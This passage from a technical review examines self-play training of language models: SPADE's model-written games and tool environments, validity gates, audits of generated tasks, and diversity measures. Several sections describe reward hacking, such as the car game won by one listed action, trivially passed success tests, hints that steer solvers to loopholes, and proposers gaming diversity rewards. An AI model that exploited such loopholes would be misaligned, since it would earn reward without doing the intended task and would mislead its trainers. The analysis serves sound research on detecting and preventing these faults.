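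A memory of up to 200 past environments helps set the difficulty. It records each environment's regret and skill, and the proposer receives high-regret examples to write variations of. The model wrote all the environments in the memory, but the scores come from playing them.

### Extra checks for tool-use environments

A tool-use environment simulates a service such as a bank or a help desk. It includes tools, the records they change, and three to five user instructions that arrive one at a time. Each instruction has a success test, a line of code that inspects the records. The solver earns a reward only if it completes every instruction.

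SPADE adds two checks to the basic test that the program runs:

- A program resets the environment with several random seeds and runs every success test. It rejects the environment if a test crashes each time.
- A language model looks for instructions that no tool can satisfy, that are already satisfied at the start, or that need information the solver can't obtain.

The proposer's instructions warn against the same faults. In one example, the request is to schedule a visit "next week" and the success test accepts only dates from January 22 onward, but the solver is not told today's date.

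SPADE also instructs the proposer to trace its own solution step by step, but doesn't run that solution as part of its checks. Other builders of tool environments often run a reference solution and inspect the final state, according to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026).

### Working code can reward the wrong thing

The car game, which the proposer wrote at the start of training, has 370 lines of code and hidden facts about the grandfather's will and the loan. The player is supposed to investigate before acting. But one action listed in the opening text is to talk to the grandfather about transferring the title, and the code always makes him agree. A player who chooses this action first wins immediately and gets the full reward.

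The gas laboratory comes from step 384, near the end of training. The player must take the gas through heating, expansion and cooling, then find the net change in entropy, a measure of disorder. The physics is correct, and the answer is zero. But the program does all the calculations, and a player who always picks the first action on the list wins in four moves.

The paper reports that the share of physics environments whose opening text included the governing formula fell from 25% to 5% during training. Hiding the formula makes little difference in this game because the player doesn't need it.

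The extra checks can fail too. In a help-desk environment from step 392, they missed a fault that the language model is supposed to catch. The first instruction is to find all new, high-priority tickets, but its success test checks only that there are two such tickets. This is already true at the start, so any tool call completes the instruction. The proposer's own solution searches for "high priority new" and gets an empty list, but the environment marks the step as complete.

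The appendices acknowledge a related problem, in which a success test ignores part of an instruction. In a banking environment, the user asks to pay an invoice from a checking account, but the test verifies only which invoice was last paid, so paying from savings would also pass.

Faults like these allow reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the intended task. *SPADE* lists avoiding reward hacking as part of its training recipe, but its appendices don't give a figure for how often it happens. They report that a language model rated 97% to 98% of the environments as well-posed. *SPADE* also argues that the proposer doesn't write trivial programs to raise its reward, because the programs stay about the same length throughout training. Length is weak evidence of this, because some of the code may do nothing. In the car game, about half of the variables have no effect on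 play. The public SPADE release includes the generated environments, so other researchers could count the faults directly.

The difficulty reward only partly protects against loopholes. If the solver always finds a loophole, its win rate approaches 1 and the proposer earns almost nothing. But if the solver finds it half the time, the proposer earns at least 0.6, and can earn the other 0.4 with a hint that points toward the loophole. GRPO then reinforces the plays that used the loophole.

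Other research suggests that defects are common in environments written by language models. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) examined 500 unfiltered web environments and found an average of 12.4 defects in each. Defects that made a task infeasible were less common than other kinds but were the most likely to stop a solver from finishing.

A low crash rate doesn't show that an environment's tasks can be solved. In *Agent World Model* (2026), only about 4% of the synthetic environments produced errors during training, but each of three models failed every attempt at 24% to 28% of the tasks. The paper takes this as a sign that the tasks are hard, though some may be impossible.

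Besides wasting training, exploitable environments may contribute to misalignment in language models, and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes their contribution as disproportionately large. One precaution is to test the reward code before training, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does by running it on many automatically generated answers. This is harder in SPADE because every environment has new reward code.

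### Gains from self-written games

The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on games and compared SPADE with two fixed collections of environments, one written by the starting model before training and the other, RLVE, a set of 400 built by people. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks covering mathematics, science, programming and logic puzzles.

| Model size | Before training | Model-written fixed set | Human-built set | SPADE |
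| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 8 billion | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| 30 billion | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

SPADE did best at every model size, and its lead over the set of 400 human-designed environments was largest for the 30-billion-parameter model. This is a strong result, even if many of the games the model wrote have flaws.

About four-fifths of the largest model's gain came from four groups of Reasoning Gym puzzles, the benchmarks most similar to the training games. Science and programming scores rose by 5.4 and 4.1 points. Scores on two competition mathematics exams rose by only about 1 point each.

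### Removing the corpus, the memory and the designer's training

The researchers then removed parts of the system and retrained the 30-billion-parameter model. They also tried a fixed pool of games that GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, had written from the corpus without a memory. They chose the best checkpoint from each run using the same eight benchmarks, so all the trained scores may be slightly too high.

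| Version | Average score | Training step of best checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 50.2 | none |
| Full system | 58.3 | 303 |
| No corpus | 53.5 | 111 |
| No memory | 53.2 | 111 |
| Fixed pool written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 | 175 |
| No designer training and no memory | 40.5 | 271 |

Without either the corpus or the memory, the model kept only about 40% of the gain and peaked much earlier. Using a stronger model to write the environments didn't make up for a pool of environments that never adapted to the solver.

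The version that scored 40.5 ended up 9.7 points worse than the model before training. The paper cautions that this version lacks two components, so its gap from the full system can't be attributed to either one. The version without memory is a cleaner comparison, because it differs from this one only in having a trained designer, and it scored 12.7 points higher. Training the proposer therefore seems to matter far more here than in the Absolute Zero Reasoner, although a single run of each version leaves some uncertainty.

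The paper doesn't explain why training made the model worse. Impossible games are unlikely to be the whole reason, because every attempt at one earns the same reward, which leaves GRPO nothing to reinforce. Some games must have produced mixed results while teaching habits that lowered benchmark scores. Most of the decline was on the Reasoning Gym puzzles, where the mathematics score fell from 45.0 to 22.5.

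### Measuring variety with the Vendi score

The researchers used the Vendi score to measure how varied the environments were. A score of 10 means that a collection is as diverse as ten completely dissimilar items (*Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology*, 2025).

The calculation starts with a table of similarities between every pair of items, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Dividing the table by the number of items, n, and finding its eigenvalues gives a set of numbers that add up to 1 and reflect how the items group together. *The Vendi Score* (2022) defines the score as

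Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

where λ stands for each eigenvalue in turn. Suppose a collection has four games, made up of two identical mazes and two identical card games, and the mazes have nothing in common with the card games. The nonzero eigenvalues are ½ and ½, so the score is 2. Four identical games would score 1, and four unrelated ones would score 4.

SPADE divides the score by the number of environments. The result was 0.68 for the full system, or about 68 distinct environments per hundred, and 0.04 for the version without the corpus. Between steps 290 and 312, the version without the corpus wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row, changing only the layout and minor rules. Over the same steps, the full system's games covered subjects such as probability, volcanoes, blood disorders and radar.

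The corpus kept the subjects varied. But the version that fell to 40.5 also used the corpus and had a diversity of 0.70, slightly higher than the full system's, so varied tasks alone did not help. The GPT-5.5 pool had a diversity of only 0.12 and still scored 53.0, although the researchers treat that figure separately because they generated the pool differently.

Variety may still be necessary. When the researchers limited the full system to two of its six skills, its average fell from 58.3 to 53.7. They also note that the version without the corpus performed best near step 100, at about the time its environments were most diverse. This timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the version without memory peaked at the same step without losing diversity.

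The Vendi score also depends on the similarity measure, which here compares the text of the environments. Two laboratory games about different sciences can therefore count as distinct even if the player wins both by always choosing the first action listed.

### Gains in tool use

The researchers trained separate models on tool-use environments and tested them on three benchmarks. BFCL's multi-turn section tests function calls over a series of requests, τ²-bench simulates customer service, and ACEBench-Agent contains tasks that require several dependent actions. The table shows scores before and after training.

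| Model size | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench | ACEBench-Agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | 22.0 → 32.3 | 31.0 → 34.8 | 48.4 → 57.3 |
| 8 billion | 35.4 → 41.8 | 26.2 → 29.5 | 60.0 → 69.0 |
| 30 billion | 49.0 → 54.7 | 49.0 → 52.6 | 62.0 → 75.9 |

All nine scores improved. For the largest model, gains were larger on benchmarks that more closely resemble the training environments. The proposer's instructions deliberately describe the same general type of task as the benchmarks but include no benchmark questions.

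*SPADE* also reports that its largest model outperforms four specialized systems on BFCL and ACEBench-Agent, but the nearest competitors had 14 and 8 billion parameters. Among models with 8 billion parameters, SPADE scored 41.8 on BFCL, while its competitors scored 41.9 to 45.0. AgentScaler, which is the same size as SPADE's largest model, scored higher on τ²-bench (61.8 versus 52.6). These comparisons are rough because the systems used different starting models, training data and test procedures. The researchers didn't train a model on a fixed set of tool environments under the same conditions, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from adapting the tasks to the solver.

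SPADE acknowledges that its proposer can't write environments more complex than its base model can express, although larger models and longer programs extend that range. The learning algorithm is still designed by people, and SPADE doesn't change it. SPADE also offers no proof that hint-based regret produces the best sequence of tasks in practice, and its benchmarks test a fixed set of abilities, not whether a model can keep improving indefinitely.

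## Which bad tasks the checks remove and which they let through

SPADE's games show that a program can run without errors and still make a poor training task. The other systems admit bad tasks too, but which ones depends on what their checks can test. The table compares the seven systems on five faults:

- A malformed task has missing parts, breaks the required format or doesn't run.
- A wrong gold answer causes correct attempts to fail. In SCOPE the equivalent is a wrong criterion, and in SPADE a wrong rule for success.
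- An ambiguous question has several defensible answers, but the system accepts only some of them.
- A task the solver can't solve is one that it never gets right at its current level.
- A task of no value looks sound and suitably difficult but teaches nothing useful, like a game with a loophole.

"Rules out" means the fault can't normally get past the system's checks. "Discourages" means a reward or an unreliable filter makes the fault less common, and "misses" means nothing in the system reliably targets it. These marks describe each system's design, not measured error rates.

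| System and outside source | Malformed task | Wrong gold answer | Ambiguous question | Task the solver can't solve | Task of no value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner (Python interpreter) | Rules out | Rules out | Discourages | Discourages | Misses |
| Self-play SWE-RL (repository) | Rules out | Rules out | Rules out | Discourages | Misses |
| SPICE (documents) | Rules out | Discourages | Misses | Discourages | Misses |
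| SCOPE (criteria from documents) | Discourages | Misses | Discourages | Discourages | Misses |
| Search Self-play (search engine) | Rules out | Discourages | Discourages | Discourages | Misses |
| Tool-R0 (tool definitions) | Discourages | Discourages | Discourages | Discourages | Misses |
| SPADE (environments as code) | Rules out | Misses in games, discourages in tool use | Misses in games, discourages in tool use | Discourages | Discourages |

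Malformed tasks are the easiest to catch, because a program can test for them. The systems differ more in how they handle wrong gold answers. Only the Absolute Zero Reasoner and Self-play SWE-RL get their answers by running code, and the solver has to match the result or repair the code. In Self-play SWE-RL, the reliability of this check depends on the quality of the project's tests. In the other systems, a model supplies the answer, the criteria or the question meant to lead to the answer, and any check on the meaning also comes from a model.

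All seven systems make unsolvable tasks less common, but Search Self-play relies on its retrieval check alone to do this, because its reward is highest when the solver always fails. Unsolvable tasks mostly waste computation, sometimes a lot of it. Late in the main run of *SPADE*, the solver won between 20% and 80% of the time in only about a third of the environments, even after the proposer had trained for hundreds of steps.

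Almost nothing in these systems tests whether a task is worth solving. SPADE's hint reward comes closest, but it can also reward a hint that points to a loophole.

### Separating the validity check from the reward

The best evidence on which faults do the most damage comes from *Survive or Collapse* (Pu et al., May 2026), which separately varies two parts of self-play that most systems change together. These are data gating, which determines what tasks enter training, and reward grounding, which determines whether the reward depends on the interpreter or only on the model.

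When the gate is on, a Python task must pass the two-run interpreter check before it enters training. Without the gate, the software accepts any response it can parse.

The solver's grounded reward is 1 for matching the interpreter's output and 0 otherwise. Its intrinsic reward is the share of its 16 rollouts that give the same answer, so an answer that appears 12 times earns 0.75 whether or not it is correct. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's pass rate, which is measured against the interpreter's output in the grounded version and against the output the proposer predicts for its program in the intrinsic version.

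All runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base and lasted up to 700 steps. The table shows percentage accuracy at predicting the output of programs in Python and in the tiny artificial language.

| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Artificial language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | none | none | 14 | 53 |
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 71 | 61 |
| On | Grounded | Intrinsic | 67 | 63 |
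| On | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 67 | 60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.2 | 50 |
| Off | Intrinsic | Grounded | 0.6 | 58 |
| Off | Grounded | Intrinsic | 0.2 | 38 |
| Off | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 0.7 | 18 |

When both rewards were intrinsic, Python accuracy rose from 14% to 67% with the gate on and fell to 0.7% with it off, in two runs that differed only in the gate. The same pattern appeared on tests of predicting a program's input and of writing code, so the collapse wasn't limited to the task used in training.

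When the gate was off and the solver was trained with an intrinsic reward, it learned to agree with itself on wrong answers. Within about 200 steps, almost all of its rollouts agreed and almost all were wrong, so its average reward exceeded its true accuracy by nearly 1, the largest possible difference. GRPO learns from differences in reward between rollouts, so with none left, further training cannot correct the solver.

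The gate probably prevents this because when a program has only one possible output, correct rollouts all give that output, while incorrect ones tend to differ from each other. When a program is ambiguous, correct rollouts can differ too.

### What the experiment leaves open

The collapse of the runs with a grounded solver reward is harder to explain. Pu and colleagues attribute it to ambiguous programs that made even the interpreter's output uninformative. But an uninformative reward should leave the model close to its starting accuracy of 14%, and these runs ended below 1%, so something must have rewarded bad answers. The paper doesn't specify which answer counts as correct when a program crashes, so the solver may have learned a stock response to broken programs and then given it for working ones.

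The proposer's reward may also have contributed to the collapse. The paper defines it so that a task the solver never passes earns the full reward, whereas the Absolute Zero Reasoner gives such a task no reward. With the gate off, the proposer therefore had a strong incentive to write programs with unpredictable output. Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested is enough without the gate, but both of their proposer rewards create this incentive. A reward that peaks at a pass rate of one half might have slowed or prevented the collapse.

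The results on the artificial language give the gate more limited support. The test has 150 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points. The drops to 38% and 18% are clearly real, but the scores of 50% and 58% can't be distinguished from the starting score. The gains with the gate on are also modest.

Pu and colleagues also report a "Grounded Proposer Paradox". In Python, with the gate off and an intrinsic solver reward, the solver collapsed faster when the proposer had access to the true outputs. They attribute this to the proposer writing cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver's answers to agree. In the artificial language, however, the run with the grounded proposer ended at 38% and the run without it at 18%, so the paradox may depend on the kind of task.

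The table has one result per configuration and omits one of the four combinations with the gate on. These results are enough to establish a difference as large as 67% versus 0.7%, but not to rank the gated runs.

### A gate that leaks

Real checks usually catch some bad programs and miss others, so Pu and colleagues let each program that failed the check into training with a fixed probability (the leak), using intrinsic rewards for both roles. Python accuracy was 67.4% with no leak, 66.8% with a leak of 5% and 65.1% with a leak of 20%, but only 0.4% with a leak of 40%.

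The problem showed up earlier in the training data than in the test scores. With a leak of 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44, although its test score had barely changed. The average over a broader set of tests reacted later, and was still slightly above its starting point at a leak of 40%, when output prediction had already collapsed.

These thresholds are approximate. In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. That run's accuracy at step 450 was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% for the run that stayed strict. But the run that leaked 5% from the beginning did almost as well as the strict one. It would be odd for a leak to do more harm when it starts later, so part of the difference may be random variation between runs.

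Even so, self-play seems less tolerant of bad data than training on fixed tasks. As Pu and colleagues note, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* found that training on a fixed set keeps most of its usual gain with up to 15% wrong labels. They also cite a theoretical result that learning on fixed tasks breaks down only when a check admits bad tasks more readily than good ones. Their own gate admitted every good task and was still far from that point when accuracy collapsed. They suggest that self-play amplifies the damage because bad tasks change the model that writes the next ones.

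Even with a strict gate, the model stopped improving late in training, when fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool and the solver had exhausted the old tasks. Loosening the gate didn't help. Pu and colleagues recommend adding outside tasks or changing the curriculum instead.

### From programs to documents

The check in these experiments tests whether a question has one stable answer. For Python tasks, a computer can do this easily by running the program again. For documents, a person or a model has to judge whether the passage supports exactly one answer, so the check can remove some bad tasks but not all of them.

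Some evidence suggests that checking tasks matters for training. Search Self-play hardly improved without its retrieval check, even though its gold answers came from existing datasets. SCOPE without its two task checks ended slightly below its starting score. The versions of SCOPE with and without the checks performed about equally well through the second iteration and differed only in the third, so a shorter experiment would have missed the problem.

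But Kwan and colleagues also used those checks to decide whether the proposer could earn its difficulty reward, so removing them changed both the tasks that entered training and the proposer's incentives. The experiment shows that the checks were useful, but not whether they helped by filtering the training tasks.

SPICE's validity test checks only format, yet Liu and colleagues trained it for 640 steps and reported gains on all four base models. This suggests that, despite the Python result, not every self-play system needs a strict check on meaning.

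SPICE may have avoided collapse because its bad tasks do less damage. The output of an ambiguous program can be arbitrary, whereas the gold answer to an ambiguous question about a passage is usually at least plausible, so a solver that reasons well will often find it. SPICE also gives the proposer almost no reward for a question that the solver never answers correctly, which removes the incentive that may have worsened the Python collapse.

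Poor gating probably also harms document-based training, but more gradually. The Python thresholds are unlikely to carry over, since they come from one small model, a narrow task and rewards based on agreement. A direct test would be to train the same document-based system with and without a check that the passage supports the answer, keeping the proposer's reward unchanged. Neither SPICE nor SCOPE includes this comparison.

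### A fixed check can weaken as the proposer learns

The share of bad tasks in training depends on the check's error rates and on how many of the proposals are bad. If b is the share of proposals that are bad, g the share of good proposals that pass and f the share of bad proposals that pass, then

bad share of accepted tasks = b × f / (b × f + (1 − b) × g)

In an invented example, a check passes 95% of good tasks and 10% of bad ones. If 300 of 1,000 proposals are bad, the check accepts 665 good tasks and 30 bad ones, so about 4% of the accepted tasks are bad. If the proposer changes and 800 of its 1,000 proposals are bad, the same check, with the same pass rates, accepts 190 good tasks and 80 bad ones, so about 30% of the accepted tasks are bad.

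Training can also make a proposer more likely to generate bad tasks that pass the check, if some of those tasks earn a high difficulty reward. If the check comes to accept 30% of bad tasks instead of 10%, the bad share of accepted tasks rises to 12% in the first case and 56% in the second.

Selecting tasks by difficulty can then increase the share of bad tasks further. Suppose the solver has mastered most of the 665 good tasks in the first case, and only 133 still give mixed results. If half of the 30 bad tasks also give mixed results, perhaps because the solver is guessing, 15 of the remaining 148 tasks are bad. The share of bad tasks has then risen from 4% to 10%, with no change in the proposer or the check.

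Training can also reduce the share of invalid tasks, which more than halved in SearchMaster as the proposer learned. A check that works well at the start may therefore become more or less effective, and the only way to tell which is to take new samples of accepted tasks.

### What audits of accepted tasks have found

Few studies directly audit accepted tasks, especially in self-play. None of the seven main systems appears to have had people check a random sample of accepted tasks for correct answers. Some related work used stronger models instead, as when GPT-4o checked R-Zero's labels. The more thorough human audits come from systems whose task generator doesn't learn from a solver.

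The most informative evidence is from *Firefly*, the collection of tasks based on real tools. Lu and colleagues gave annotators 50 tasks that the judge model had accepted and 50 that it had rejected, without revealing which were which. The table shows the percentage that met each standard.

| Standard | Accepted tasks | Rejected tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear enough to construct the tool call | 84 | 64 |
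| Only one defensible answer | 82 | 66 |
| Every part of the answer supported by a tool's output | 80 | 72 |
| All three | 78 | 38 |

A fifth of the accepted tasks failed the annotators' test of the label, although the paper describes its labels as "correct by construction" because Claude called the tools before writing the questions. A model can evidently work from real tool output and still write a flawed question or answer.

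The judge accepted 5,144 of 9,275 candidates. If the two samples are representative, it passed about 72% of the good tasks and 31% of the bad ones, reducing the bad share from about 40% to 22%. These estimates are rough, since samples of 50 leave a margin of error of more than 10 points. The judge may also have rejected some good tasks because they failed its separate tests of realism and difficulty. Even so, a judge with these pass rates would offer little protection if the proposer got worse. If 80% of the candidates were bad, about 63% of the accepted tasks would be bad too.

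Code tasks also contain errors. People checked 150 tasks from *X-Coder*, a system that generates programming problems with solutions and tests. According to *X-Coder* (2026), 90% of the tasks were well defined, 87.3% had a correct reference solution, and 87.3% had correct expected test outputs. In 94% of the cases with incorrect outputs, the input and output format was missing, which left the expected output empty. After the audit, the builders improved their checks by adding a simple filter for this error.

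An answer key written by a program may not match the question. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 945 tasks generated from templates and found that the tool calls stored as the answer contradicted the request in 360 of them, or 38%. In many cases the generator chose a random value for the question and a different one for the answer. Other answers ignored a condition such as "if it is in stock".

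Audits of finished agent datasets are more encouraging. Annotators considered 91 of 100 computer tasks in *AgentSynth* (2025) feasible and realistic, and agreed with its automatic verifier 88% of the time. *QUEST* (2026), which trains research agents on synthetic tasks, compared 110 verdicts from its automatic graders with human judgments. Two were wrong, and both accepted an incorrect answer. But QUEST had discarded many poor examples before this audit, so the audit doesn't measure how often the original generator made mistakes.

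Stronger checks can greatly increase the share of tasks that are feasible. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, only 48.6% of tasks in raw model-written web environments were feasible. Three rounds of checking and repair raised this to 90.7%. Simple rules removed structural errors but missed faults in the sequence of steps needed to finish a task. Agents trained on the raw environments learned poorly because faults in the environments caused many of their failures.

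Checking for one specific shortcut can also help. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) tested whether a solver could pass command-line tasks by replaying output it could already see. Without this check, the system accepted 3,252 tasks, of which 9.9% had wrong reference outputs or allowed a shortcut. With it, the system accepted 3,000 tasks, an audit found no faults, and training on this smaller set produced a better model.

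Better benchmark scores can't replace these audits, because a model can learn useful habits from a flawed set of tasks. One R-Zero model, for example, was still improving when fewer than half of its labels were correct. Good tasks can also fail to help if the solver has already mastered them. Yang and colleagues recommend evaluating a model's ability, the accuracy of its feedback and the quality of its training tasks separately.

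For self-play, the *Firefly* audit would be most useful if researchers repeated it at several points during training, on both accepted and rejected tasks. They could then tell whether the proposals or the check had become worse. A sample of 100 accepted tasks would be enough to detect a large change. If 10% were bad, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points.

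## What grounding costs in the range and novelty of tasks

Any check that keeps out bad tasks also keeps out good tasks it cannot test, so a well-checked system could end up training on a narrow set of sound problems. But a proposer with no outside source may also repeat the same few tasks, even though it is free to write anything.

### Tasks that are both new and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define a system as open-ended if an observer would find its outputs both novel and learnable. The system produces a sequence of outputs, and the observer tries to predict later ones from those it has already seen. If L(t, T) is the observer's expected error in predicting output number T after seeing the first t, the two conditions are:

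- **Novelty:** for any t and any later T, there is an even later output T′ for which L(t, T′) is greater than L(t, T).
- **Learnability:** L(t′, T) is less than L(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

The outputs become harder and harder to predict for an observer who stops learning, but studying more of the sequence improves an observer's predictions.

In self-play, the outputs are tasks, and the solver is the natural choice of observer. The version of SPADE without a corpus wrote the same maze game 41 times in a row, so it fails the novelty condition. A proposer that writes programs with unpredictable output fails the learnability condition, because no amount of training would help the solver predict that output.

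The difficulty reward encourages learnability because it favors tasks that the solver can sometimes do. It does little to encourage novelty, since the hundredth variation on a puzzle gets the same reward as the first if the solver still fails it half the time.

A training run of a few hundred steps cannot show that a system will produce new tasks forever. In practice, open-endedness is a matter of degree, and *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) places current systems along a continuum. The formal definition of open-endedness also doesn't require the outputs to be valuable, so a system could satisfy it by producing learnable trivia endlessly.

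### What each kind of grounding leaves out

The table compares the tasks that each of the seven systems can pose.

| System | Tasks it can pose | Examples of what it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | Puzzles about Python functions that always return the same output | Interaction, and questions without an exact answer |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Bugs in existing repositories that tests can detect in under 90 seconds | New projects, untested behavior, code that works but is hard to read |
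| SPICE | Questions about 20,000 documents, with four options or a very short answer | Explanations, plans, subjects outside the documents |
| SCOPE | Four types of writing task on subjects in Wikipedia | Subjects outside Wikipedia, and qualities that its few criteria don't mention |
| Search Self-play | Questions that lead to one of 50,000 given answers | Questions with several good answers, events after 2018 |
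| Tool-R0 | Requests in 32 domains that need one or two tool calls | Long sequences of calls, arguments that contain lists |
| SPADE | Games for six skills, and simulated services | Real software, and worlds too complex for the model to program |

Some of these limits come from the designers' choices and would be easy to relax. Tool-R0's list of domains and its maximum of two calls are settings. The Absolute Zero Reasoner bans Python's `random` package because a task must give the same output in both runs of its validity check. But a program can use randomness and still be repeatable. The word game in *SPADE* picks its secret word at random using a seed (a starting number), and the same seed always gives the same word.

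Other limits come from how answers are checked. SPICE compares answers by exact match, which would reject almost every correct answer that was a paragraph long. Self-play SWE-RL can't reward code for being clear, because tests only check whether it works.

These restrictions limit the kinds of tasks, but not necessarily their number. There are infinitely many deterministic programs, so the Absolute Zero Reasoner will never run out of possible puzzles, but it may practice only some skills. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that training only on easily verified tasks leads to "jagged intelligence", which is strong in some areas and weak in others. The gains in mathematics from code puzzles show that some skills do carry over. But code puzzles seem less likely to teach a model to notice that a user's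 request is ambiguous.

### The cost of rejected proposals

The proposer has to write about 1/a proposals for each usable task, where a is the share that passes the check. In Wu and colleagues' rerun of Search Self-play, 8.3% passed early in training, so each question took about 12 proposals. Once half pass, it takes two. Pu and colleagues reported the most extreme case, in which fewer than 1% of proposals entered the training pool late in a run, so each new task took more than 100.

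These rates measure wasted proposals, not wasted computing time, which papers rarely break down. A rejected question may use very little computing time, because the solver never attempts it. A task that passes the check but is far too easy or too hard can use much more. SPADE's solver plays each set of 24 games 1,920 times in total, counting plays with and without hints. Even late in training, most of those plays went to games that it won less than 20% or more than 80% of the time. Stricter validity checks wouldn't change this, because a valid task can still be too easy or too hard.

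### Proposers without an outside source repeat themselves

*SPADE* argues that a proposer working only from its own output has no source of novelty except its weights, so it drifts toward patterns it already favors. It cites a May 2026 blog post by Hamish Ivison, *Diversity as the bottleneck in self-play*, which reached the same conclusion. Ivison also helped create RLVE, the human-built set that SPADE used as a baseline.

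According to SPADE's summary, Ivison found that an ungrounded proposer ended up proposing only a handful of nearly identical programs. Rewarding it explicitly for diversity didn't solve the problem, because the proposer learned to exploit the reward. Giving it material from an outside corpus worked longest, but the summary doesn't give a duration, and the fix may not have been permanent.

Diversity rewards are easy to exploit because they depend on some measure of difference. If the measure compares words, a proposer can score well on it by changing the names and objects in a question, as happened with R-Zero's repetition penalty.

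In *R-Diverse*, Li and colleagues call this a "Diversity Illusion". In its local form, the proposer reuses ideas from earlier iterations. In its surface form, the proposer's questions differ in wording but need nearly the same reasoning.

To detect questions that differ only in their wording, R-Diverse uses a coding model to turn each question into a short Python function that solves it, with generic variables in place of particular objects such as apples. Another model converts each function into a list of numbers, and the system measures how similar the lists are. Questions that differ only in wording produce almost the same list.

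For the local form, R-Diverse stores the questions from earlier iterations and subtracts a penalty from the proposer's reward:

penalty = 0.5 × max(0, m − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, a − 0.25)

where m is the new question's similarity to its closest match in the store and a is its average similarity to the whole store. If m is 0.8 and a is 0.35, the penalty is 0.20. This is a large deduction, because the difficulty reward in R-Diverse is never more than 0.5. The average matters because a question can differ from every earlier one and still belong to a topic that the proposer has already covered heavily. A separate penalty discourages similar questions within the same batch.

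The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks, as Li and colleagues report them.

| System | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.4 | 52.7 |
| R-Zero | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| R-Diverse, three iterations | 50.7 | 55.4 |
| R-Diverse, five iterations | 52.6 | 56.5 |

R-Diverse was only 1.6 and 0.7 points ahead of R-Zero after three iterations. Its main advantage is that it kept improving afterward. It also gained more in mathematics than Absolute Zero, even though its answers came from majority votes and Absolute Zero's came from an interpreter. Absolute Zero was disadvantaged by practicing on code, but the result still shows that a proposer can be useful without a corpus or an interpreter.

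*OpenSIR* (2025) is another counterexample. One model writes and solves mathematics problems without external supervision and earns a reward for problems unlike earlier ones. Models trained this way outperformed both the instruction-tuned models they started from and other reinforcement learning methods.

It is unclear whether these remedies keep working in longer training runs. R-Diverse trains its proposer for 25 steps in total, five per iteration. This may be too few for the proposer to learn to exploit the new similarity measure, for example by adding pointless steps to a familiar solution so that it looks different. By comparison, SPADE's version without a corpus took more than 100 training steps to peak and start declining.

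### Rewards can rise when tasks have little more to teach

An interpreter doesn't ensure variety either. Liu, Qi and colleagues studied self-play with the same three types of code puzzle as the Absolute Zero Reasoner. They measured the "epiplexity" of the generated tasks, the amount of structure in them that a model with limited computing power can learn. Random noise contains a lot of information but has low epiplexity because it has no pattern to learn.

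The solver's average reward on abduction tasks rose from 0.15 to 0.57 between the first and second of nine iterations, while the tasks' epiplexity rose only from 48,800 to 49,400 bits. Epiplexity varied considerably from one iteration to the next throughout the experiment. Liu, Qi and colleagues conclude that reward can rise steadily even when the tasks are unstable or degenerate.

They argue that self-play needs outside information to continue, but that adding more data isn't enough. The proposer should be able to seek out whatever would challenge the solver. They also argue that the model's capacity has to grow, for example through more parameters or more computation per answer, because a model of fixed capacity can learn only so much from any source. None of the seven systems increases the size of its model during training.

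### Harder tasks without a wider reach

One way to test whether self-play teaches a model anything new is to compare the model before and after self-play, giving it many attempts at each problem. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the original model can also find the answer given enough attempts, self-play may have made success more frequent without making new problems solvable.

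Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving one problem and a 1% chance of solving another. Training raises the first to 60% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 5.5% to 30%. With 500 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model can solve only the first.

Chae and colleagues compared 3- and 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero models with the Qwen coding models they were trained from, using the coding benchmarks HumanEval+ and MBPP+ and the AIME mathematics exam. The trained models did better with few attempts and the base models did better with many, though the difference at large numbers of attempts was not statistically significant. There is therefore no clear evidence that self-play reduced the range of problems the models could solve, and no sign that it increased that range.

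Yet the proposed tasks became harder during training, as their falling pass rates showed. The two findings are compatible because the Absolute Zero Reasoner rewards its proposer only for tasks that the solver sometimes passes, and training makes those successful attempts more likely. Later tasks can have lower pass rates and still depend on methods that the base model would occasionally use.

Chae and colleagues also argue theoretically that self-play can't produce a solution to which the base model assigns zero probability. Language models normally assign at least a tiny probability to any text, so this rules out fewer solutions than it may seem to. In practice, though, training can't reinforce a correct solution that never appears in a rollout. Easier problems might help by teaching the steps of such a solution separately, until the whole solution becomes likely enough to appear.

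Chae and colleagues also found that the proposer's and solver's outputs both became more predictable as training continued, although the proposer's stayed more varied. Freezing the proposer slowed the loss of variety in the 3-billion-parameter model. They suggest rewarding diverse proposals, but Ivison found that a proposer could exploit this kind of reward. The study by Chae and colleagues covers only one system and two small models, and it can't show whether documents would extend what a model can do.

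### A proof checker needs help choosing theorems

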